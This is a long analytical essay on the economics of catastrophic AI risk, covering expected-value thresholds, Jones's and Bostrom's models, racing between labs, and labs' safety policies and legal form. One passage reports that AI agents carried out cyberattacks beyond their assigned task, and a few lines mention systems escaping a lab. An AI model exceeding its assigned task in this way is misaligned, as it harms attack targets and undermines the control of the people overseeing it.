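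Unlike a factory's smoke, the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be measured. If AI development carried a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, ten years would still pass without one about 90% of the time, so a lab can infer little from a clean record. A catastrophe that kills everyone would also leave nobody to clean up, receive compensation or learn from the mistake. Its victims would include the lab's own customers, shareholders and managers, so the harm wouldn't fall only on outsiders.

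It also ends the benefits, so a lab can't add up gains and losses separately, as the mixed objective does. Let B be the value of the technology if all goes well, p the probability of catastrophe, and L what people lose in a catastrophe besides B, above all the rest of the lives they would have had anyway. The expected value is

(1 − p)·B − p·L

Suppose the lab can take a step, such as training a more capable model, that raises B by 5% and p from zero to 1%. Before the step the expected value is B. Afterward it is 0.99 × 1.05·B − 0.01·L, or 1.0395·B − 0.01·L. The step is worth taking only if L is below 3.95 times B.

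In general, a step that raises B by a fraction g and the risk from zero to p is worth taking if

L/B < g/p − 1 − g

The table shows the highest acceptable L, as a multiple of B.

| Increase in B | Added risk 0.1% | Added risk 1% | Added risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.95 | 3.95 | never worth taking |
| 20% | 198.8 | 18.8 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 998 | 98 | 18 |

In the top right cell, the lab would keep 95% of 105% of B, which is slightly less than B, so even a lab that put no weight on L would turn that step down. In the pollution model, a firm with α at zero ignores the harm, but a lab that cares only about its users still has some reason to avoid a catastrophe, because those users would lose the product.

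If the lab weights the benefit B by β and the loss L by α, the threshold becomes 3.95·β/α. For example, a lab that gives L half the weight of B takes the step as long as L is less than 7.9 times B.

Use and capability also affect each other. Suppose B is 100 and L is 500. The lab turns down the 5% step because L is 5 times B. If it then signs up more users for its existing model, raising B to 160 without adding risk, L is only about 3.1 times B and the step becomes worth taking. The 5% improvement is worth more because more people benefit from it, while L is unchanged. This resembles the earlier result that large markets favor expansion. A lab that expands only the safe kind of output can therefore end up with a reason to expand the dangerous kind.

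A rival's chance of causing a catastrophe, however high, doesn't change the threshold if it is independent of the lab's. The gain from the step and the extra loss both matter only if the rival hasn't already destroyed everything, so the rival's risk reduces both in the same proportion. As with pollution, the danger from others helps to justify the step only if the step reduces that danger, but a small reduction can be enough. With L at 5 times B, the step becomes worthwhile if it cuts the rivals' risk from 10% to 9.8%.

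### Why a selfish developer is partly careful

Models of AI races usually treat a disaster as the loss of the prize, so even a selfish developer counts part of the harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each developer gives up speed for safety, the fastest wins a prize worth 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. When the developers know each other's capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by its *enmity*, which measures how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, it accepts a 50% chance of disaster. It limits the risk only to protect its prize and gives no weight to other people's lives. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers who skip precautions work faster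 but risk their own winnings. If skipping precautions makes work 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, developers tend to be careful for their own sake when the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful, but competition pushes them to skip precautions.

A developer takes more care if it has less to lose from a rival winning the race. Bova and colleagues study a *windfall clause*, a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. If the developers in the example pledge half of the prize to causes they all value as much as their own profits, enmity effectively falls to 0.2, and the winner with a lead of 0.2 chooses full safety, even though no developer has become more altruistic toward outsiders.

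### How large the benefits would have to be

Consumer surplus covers only part of B. Someone who would pay $100 a month for an AI service and pays $20 gains $960 a year. Adding up these gains across all users leaves out patients who benefit from a drug that a company discovered with AI, and workers who lose their jobs to AI. The total also reflects only the value of today's models, while the case for building more capable ones depends on what they might do later.

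US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, Jones notes in the 2025 paper. That is more than a year's GDP per person. The user who gains $960 a year would need just over a century of gains to make up for a 1% risk, or about a year for a risk of one in ten thousand. To justify a risk of 1% or more, AI would have to bring much larger benefits than useful subscriptions do, such as making people several times richer or extending their lives.

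Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk such gains could justify. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that society lets it run, and each year also brings a 1% risk of extinction. Society should keep going as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the risk. In formula terms, it continues while

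u(c) / (u′(c)·c) ≤ g / δ

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c a year, u′(c) is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar, g is growth and δ is the yearly risk. Jones puts a year of American life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10, and AI is worth running. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side drops to 5, and society should stop at once.

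The formula with B and L gives nearly the same test. If B stands for everything people consume, a year of life is worth six times B, so L is 5 times B. That is above 3.95 times B, so the 5% step with a 1% risk fails the test.

How long society should run AI at the lower risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. Above 1, satisfaction approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, Jones finds:

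| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterward, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

As people grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the gamble gets worse each year, and quickly when γ is 2 or 3. People therefore have good reason to disagree about the gamble. Jones points out that someone poor has more to gain from higher consumption and would accept more risk than someone rich.

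In this version of the model, Jones compares AI-driven growth with no growth at all. This overstates the benefit of AI, because economies also grow without it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds growth without AI to the comparison and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

### Longer lives

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year, treats the extinction risk as a single gamble at the start, and lets AI reduce ordinary deaths. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking when people would otherwise live 100 years on average.

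| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and a life expectancy of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When wealth can add only a little to people's satisfaction, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe. Doubling life expectancy justifies a much larger risk, because people would be risking years of life to gain more of them.

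A lower discount rate, which gives the distant future more weight, can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points. If AI doesn't extend lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI does extend lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Part of that jump comes from keeping the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones says this isn't important and gives another example, in which the number of births is fixed and life expectancy doubles. The acceptable risk in that example is 50%, which is still very high but well below 91%.

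The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes longer life the center of the argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching an AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cured aging and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

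(1 − p)·1,400 > 40

so any risk of extinction below about 97% would be worth taking.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and, in this first calculation, treats a year of life in the distant future like a year now. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different thresholds:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's starting point | 97% |
| AI raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60 | 33% |
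| People discount future years at 3% a year | 44% |
| Future people count for 1,400 years of life per person alive today | 49% |
| Future people count for 14,000 years | 9% |
| Future people count for 140,000 years | 1% |

The discount rate works like an extra death rate. At 3%, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 years as about 33. The last three rows assume that future people would live equally well with or without a launch now, so a launch can only harm them. If they also benefited from an early launch, the thresholds would be higher. The 14,000 years correspond to 175 future people, each living to 80, for every person alive today.

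So the 97% depends heavily on leaving future people out. According to a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom planned to include the view that reducing extinction risk comes first, but left it for later work.

### When waiting saves lives

A lab can also wait until its system is safer. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and counts those deaths as a harm of delay. If a superintelligence would prevent nearly all of them, waiting another year saves lives only when that year's safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than roughly the share of people who die during the year.

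Under most of Bostrom's assumptions, the best delay before launch is at most a few years. It is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk is soon low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting the future lengthens the best delay if life after the launch would only be longer, but shortens it if life would also be much better.

The short delays partly result from how Bostrom models death. He assumes a constant death rate that gives everyone 40 more years on average, so 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.8% of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people with decades left to live don't die soon. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work reduces it at a rate of 10% a year. Without discounting, the best delay is about three months if 2.5% of people die each year and about 11 years if 0.8%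 do. The 11-year figure should be somewhat lower, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. A lab that used this argument to justify releasing a system now instead of ten years from now would be relying on this simplified death rate.

Bostrom's more detailed model divides the wait into the time before the system is built and the time between building and deploying it. Safety research goes faster once researchers have the actual system to study, so it is often best to build it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment. This means expanding capability while holding back use, the reverse of the lab that sells its current model widely and postpones the next one. Which approach is safer depends on the source of the risk. The pause helps if most of the risk comes from deployment, but a system that can escape from the lab is dangerous while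 researchers study it. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Adopting a technology before knowing its risks

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives another reason for waiting. Even without safety research, society learns something from each year that passes without a disaster. In the paper's model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors won't be able to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how powerful the technology has become by then.

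In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the probability that it is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the disaster came, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the rest follow slowly. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

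Faster growth from a new technology can slow its adoption, but only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. Faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years of delay matter relatively little. It also makes a disaster worse, because society would be stuck with a more powerful harmful technology. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption.

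The long waits also depend on the modest assumption that AI starts out only as productive as the existing technology, so at first nobody gains by switching. If AI were 50% more productive from the start and then improved by 2.6% a year, then by the same formula about 12% of sectors would adopt it at once and all of them within about 29 years.

In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they count only the fraction of the damage that falls on them. That fraction plays the same role as α in the mixed objective. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media companies, which might profit from disinformation that greatly damages democracy. Setting the same tax for every sector can slow adoption but can't change the order, while a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can.

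Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. That works for harms that start small, such as students learning less because they rely on AI. A small experiment is less reassuring if a single system could cause a catastrophe. The example also assumes a limit on the damage, and Acemoglu and Lensman note that extinction may require a different calculation.

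### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much society should spend to make it safer, which amounts to buying abatement. In the paper's baseline, the risk of extinction without spending is 1%, and it comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further dollar would remove less.

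Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, but people value their lives so highly that the spending is still worthwhile in the model. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If the AI risk is 0.5%, optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP. If society also cares about one future generation as large as the present population, it rises to 29.5%.

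Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. The average therefore combines cases where safety spending works with cases where it does little. A lab that thinks nobody knows how to make its systems safer has no reason in this model to spend heavily on safety, and it can reduce the risk only by building less.

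A selfish lab would spend far less on reducing catastrophic risk than society should. Suppose its owners and staff number 5,000, and each values their own life at $10 million. Together they would pay $500 million to avoid a 1% risk of death. At the same rate, the roughly 340 million people in the United States would pay $34 trillion. The lab's $500 million is part of the harm term, but it is less than 1/50,000 of the American part.

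### Invented numbers

All these results rest on probabilities that nobody knows. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in the 2023 paper "completely made up". Yet if γ is 1, society should run AI for 40 years at the lower risk and stop immediately at the higher one. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10%, and doubled that figure to include lesser disasters. The experts had no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

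In his discussion of Jones's spending paper, the economist Danial Lashkari grants that the uncertainty is huge but argues that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones also says he can't give the exact number. The calculations are more useful for finding which assumptions matter. Jones's richer model, for example, gives the highest risk worth taking without needing an estimate of the actual risk, and readers can judge whether AI is likely to exceed that limit. With γ = 2 and no medical breakthroughs, someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% should both oppose running AI.

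The choice of γ is harder to defend. With γ at 1 or below, infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher values, which many economists also use. But higher values have a strange consequence too. They put a ceiling on satisfaction, so beyond some point no improvement in living standards, however large, would justify even a small additional risk. Studies of what people pay for safety can't settle the question, because they cover people at today's incomes and the models depend on what those people would want if they were 55 times richer.

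Bostrom faces the same difficulty with years of life. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so he also tries a version in which extra years gradually lose value. His curvature is mild (0.26, a typical value in health economics) and lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%. A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. People's choices about ordinary medical treatments are weak evidence for which curvature is right for a life of 1,400 years.

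### People who never agreed to the risk

Patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but a lab that launches a dangerous system decides for everyone. Even if the average person gains, many individuals may not. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor would want an earlier launch than young people who are content with their lives. An average gain across all of them doesn't mean the young have agreed to the risk.

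People also care about more than their own years of life. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children favors waiting but concern for aging parents favors hurrying. In another exchange about the paper, a critic argued that such a calculation shouldn't guide society's decisions. The reply was that governments usually consider even less, since they care little about people in other countries. That is true of many governments, but it doesn't justify basing this decision on so few considerations.

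Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, raise a similar concern about the opposite extreme, where future people count for so much that society should reduce the risk of extinction even if everyone alive now must make extreme sacrifices. They argue that a democratic government can't make policy that way. They also think it doesn't have to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already calls for spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

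The people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it either, so consent doesn't settle the matter in favor of waiting. But people can vote on whether to keep waiting and can change their minds next year, whereas they can't reverse a lab's decision to launch a system if it kills everyone.

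## What AI labs say they are pursuing

The leaders of AI labs have written a lot about why they build a technology they consider dangerous. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude, which competes with it. Google DeepMind develops Google's most advanced models. Safe Superintelligence has no product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing until it has done so.

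OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 and still had it on its website in June 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a newer list in *Our principles* (April 2026). Anthropic's legal purpose appears on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's mission. The table sorts these statements into what each lab wants to achieve, what it wants to avoid, and any rule for choosing between the two. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

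| Statement | Benefit | Harm | Rule for ranking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it |
| OpenAI's principles | General AI in the hands of as many people as possible | Catastrophes, local harms and damage to society | Caution under uncertainty, looser limits as evidence comes in |
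| Anthropic's purpose | The long-term benefit of humanity | Implied by "responsible development" | None |
| Google DeepMind's mission | AI that benefits everyone and helps solve humanity's biggest problems | Implied by "responsibility and safety" | None |
| Safe Superintelligence's founding statement | A safe superintelligence | An unsafe one | Advance as fast as possible while safety stays ahead |

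Every lab names a benefit as its goal and treats harm as something to avoid on the way. None says how much of the benefit it would give up to avoid a given harm. The benefits are broader than consumer surplus, since "all of humanity" includes people who never buy anything from the lab.

Safe Superintelligence has no customers, but its founders promised to hold back only the use of its AI and to develop its capability as quickly as safety allows. A lab's sales are therefore a poor guide to whether it is holding back development.

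*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by OpenAI researchers, says that motives other than profit, such as wanting to benefit people, generally favor responsible development and rarely work against it. In the simple model, however, a lab that expects to cure diseases has a reason to hurry that a lab interested only in money lacks, which is a reason to doubt this claim.

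The wording of these goals has changed over time. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's tax filings and finds that the 2024 mission statement no longer mentions safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the loss of the word "safely" to the company's restructuring as a for-profit business. A sentence on a tax form is weak evidence of new priorities, though, because Altman's principles still discuss safety at some length. Willison (2026) also found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" instead of its long-term benefit. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk if AI also extends lives, so the "long-term" wording may be less cautious than it sounds.

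### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI says in its Charter that it fears the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. The details are left to individual agreements, but the Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

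A firm that counts total harm would do something similar when its rival's product is about as safe as its own, because it can then cut back without making outsiders worse off. OpenAI made no such promise about a careless rival. It also wrote in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented this promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as two protections against racing. Shareholders would gain nothing from profit beyond the cap, so they would have no reason to accept a catastrophic risk for it. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured.

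Altman's principles do not repeat the promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside, but the company has not formally withdrawn the Charter. Altman still expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. He also writes that OpenAI may at some point have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". In terms of the mixed objective, this would raise α relative to β, but he does not say when or by how much. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course under the principle of adaptability.

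Anthropic described a different kind of rule in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It said it did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. If the problem turned out to be unsolvable, Anthropic saw its task as collecting the evidence and warning people so that the world could avoid building such systems. Its objective therefore depends on what it learns, so it can't be described by a fixed weight on harm.

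### From the promise of AI to its pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written long essays on both the benefits and the dangers of AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) covers the benefits, which Amodei (2026) sums up in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, faster economic growth, and a revival of democracy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which covers the dangers, he warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends that essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

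Some critics think Amodei still understates the danger. One dispute is over the claim that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Amodei called this a hidden assumption, and a commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology* objected that it is a carefully argued conclusion. The two disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and could do so even if they gave the same weight to avoiding one.

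In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Amodei compares two mistakes a lab can make. Not building AI withholds its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" had been to build carefully and compete on safety. Amodei now thinks this isn't enough, and that labs must also improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In the simple model's terms, he had relied on abatement and now wants to limit output too, at least output measured by capability.

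He gave two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's count of lives strongly favors an early launch, but it would still justify a two-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1.6 percentage points, roughly the share of people who would die in the meantime. The reduction Amodei describes would easily exceed that threshold if he is right about how much labs would learn in that time.

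In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. On this view, the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. This is a fair objection to treating p, the chance of disaster, as a constant, but it also gives a lab confident in its own methods a reason to keep building.

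### The odds that lab leaders have given

Some lab leaders have nevertheless estimated the risk. In 2023 Amodei gave a 10 to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI, spoke in February 2025 of a 20% chance of annihilation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, declined to give a figure in a July 2025 interview but called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible.

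In Jones's model with γ at 2, a 25% risk of extinction would be far too high unless AI also doubled life expectancy, which would raise the highest acceptable risk to 29%. Amodei suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could do this, extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. So his estimate of the danger is compatible with building AI, but only because his estimate of the benefits is so high.

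These figures are rough answers given in conversation, and "really badly" may include disasters that most people survive. They also describe the danger from the whole industry, but whether a lab should take its next step depends on how much that step adds to the danger. No leader has published an estimate of that increase.

Anthropic was more guarded with investors. In its prospectus, it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus barely covers the risks to everyone else, and would like AI companies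 to publish a second one for the public. A prospectus is written for people who may buy shares, so securities law explains the omission better than Anthropic's objective does. One of the warnings does concern outsiders as well as investors. Anthropic says it could not insure itself against the damages from a catastrophic incident, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. As with the harm in the pollution model, the company's costs don't include such damage until it happens.

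### Stopping at a danger level

Several labs have adopted a *threshold rule*, which sets a danger level at which the lab must stop or hold back. Below that level, the lab can expand without having to decide how much harm a given benefit is worth.

Suppose a firm in the duopoly maximizes profit but refuses to do more than $30 of harm. Each unit does $6 of harm, so the firm can sell at most 5. The table compares its output with that of a profit-maximizer and that of a firm that charges itself a fixed $4.50 per unit, when all three face a rival that cares only about profit.

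| Market size μ | Profit-maximizer | Firm with a threshold rule | Firm with a fixed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 24 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 36 | 12 | 5 | 9 |

The fixed charge gives the same output as the threshold rule when μ is 24, but it is much too strict in smaller markets and too lax in larger ones. No other fixed weights would do better. Matching the threshold firm in every small market requires both β and α to be zero, and a firm with those weights sells 8 units when μ is 24. An observer who assumed that the threshold firm only internalized harm would infer an α of 0 when μ is 12, 0.75 when μ is 24, and 1.75 when μ is 36. The firm would seem more conscientious in larger markets, even though it followed the same rule in all of them.

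The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies this approach to capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model that could open new routes to such harm reaches the Critical level and needs safeguards even during development.

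Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise requires more safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

Both policies let a lab continue once it has the safeguards, so they resemble a cap on emissions more than a cap on output. Suppose the firm in the example may emit 5 units of pollution but can remove any excess at the cost used earlier, with θ at 3. In the market of 24, it removes one unit and sells 6. Each unit removed under the cap lets the firm sell another, so harm stays at the limit, whereas under fixed weights abatement reduced harm and left output unchanged. A lab with a threshold rule can therefore spend heavily on safety research mainly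 to keep expanding. That is acceptable if the limit is low enough and the lab's tests can detect when a model has reached it.

A threshold is also more practical, because a lab can apply it after finding out only what its model can do. Choosing output by weighting benefits and harms requires the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows.

### Thresholds that depend on rivals

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

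This makes some sense. If a lab with a long lead pauses, the frontier slows because nobody else can offer the same capability for a while, whereas if a lab is level with its rivals, they soon offer what it held back. But by the displacement condition, a smaller effect is no reason to drop the pause unless the rivals are more dangerous.

The condition also fails when labs most need it, because if two labs are level, neither has a significant lead and neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, selfish developers accept more danger as their lead shrinks. Anthropic has arrived at a similar rule while aiming to benefit humanity.

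OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This last condition is close to an explicit count of total harm. OpenAI's exception is stricter than Anthropic's because a rival's position in the race isn't enough to trigger it, although OpenAI itself judges whether the last condition holds.

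On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it takes to be confident that AI systems are safe. He said Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The quoted promise makes no exception for a close race. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only together with the rest of the industry. The message gives no indication of which commitment prevails if the two conflict.

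### If careful labs don't build it

The usual defense of building dangerous AI is that someone less careful would otherwise build it. Several capable labs compete to offer similar products, so if one stopped, the others would probably replace most of what it would have built. The argument would then hold even if those rivals were only somewhat more dangerous.

But the argument has to be about the rival that would take Anthropic's place. Amodei names authoritarian powers, yet many of the customers Anthropic turned away would go to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic could then defend its expansion only if it thought those companies were more dangerous than itself, and their managers may think the same of Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that the labs are good judges of this. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*,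 she describes Silicon Valley "echo chambers" where people really believe their work is for the good of humanity.

The rival also has to do less when the careful lab does more, as it does in the duopoly, but in a race it may speed up instead. Askell and colleagues argue that competition gives each company a reason to develop faster when being first is an advantage, which they note isn't always the case. They add that AI development may be a race without a finish line, where companies hurry mainly to stay ahead. A careful lab that takes the lead could make its competitors less careful if they behave like the participants in the race experiment described earlier.

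A rival with fewer customers can still build a system capable enough to escape control, although the lost revenue may slow it down. The argument is therefore stronger for fraud and bad advice than for loss of control.

A better argument for labs is what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a careful lab leads others to copy its methods. In the earlier example, a rival reduced harm far more by copying the leader's cleaner method than the leader could by taking the rival's customers. There is at least one recent sign of such copying. Outlook India reports that after Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, Altman said OpenAI would do so too. But labs can also copy less careful rivals. Kreps asks whether American labs will loosen their safeguards as they lose users to Chinese models that answer anything.

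If each lab holds back only when the others do, they need an agreement. Amodei proposes common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among labs in democratic countries, followed by talks with authoritarian governments. He also insists that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Such restrictions directly reduce displacement, because a rival without the chips can't build what the other labs hold back from building. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

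Antitrust law is another obstacle. It forbids competitors from agreeing to sell less to raise their profits, and a regulator could see a joint pause in much the same way. Felstead worries that the mere possibility of legal action deters labs from working together on safety, and proposes legislation and official guidance to protect such cooperation. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support. He also argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far more slowly than AI, which is one reason he wants companies to start voluntarily.

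### What a public benefit corporation has to do

OpenAI and Anthropic are *public benefit corporations*, a legal form for companies that pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation.

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, sets no weights for this balance. Directors comply if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. A board could choose a high β or a high α, or stay close to maximizing profit, and still comply. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter as an example of what the legal form does achieve. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's generous offer in 2022, whatever they thought of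 him as an owner, but the directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people who would suffer external harm cannot sue to enforce it unless they also own shares. Shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price, so without the listing, a suit would have required shares worth about $30 billion. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years.

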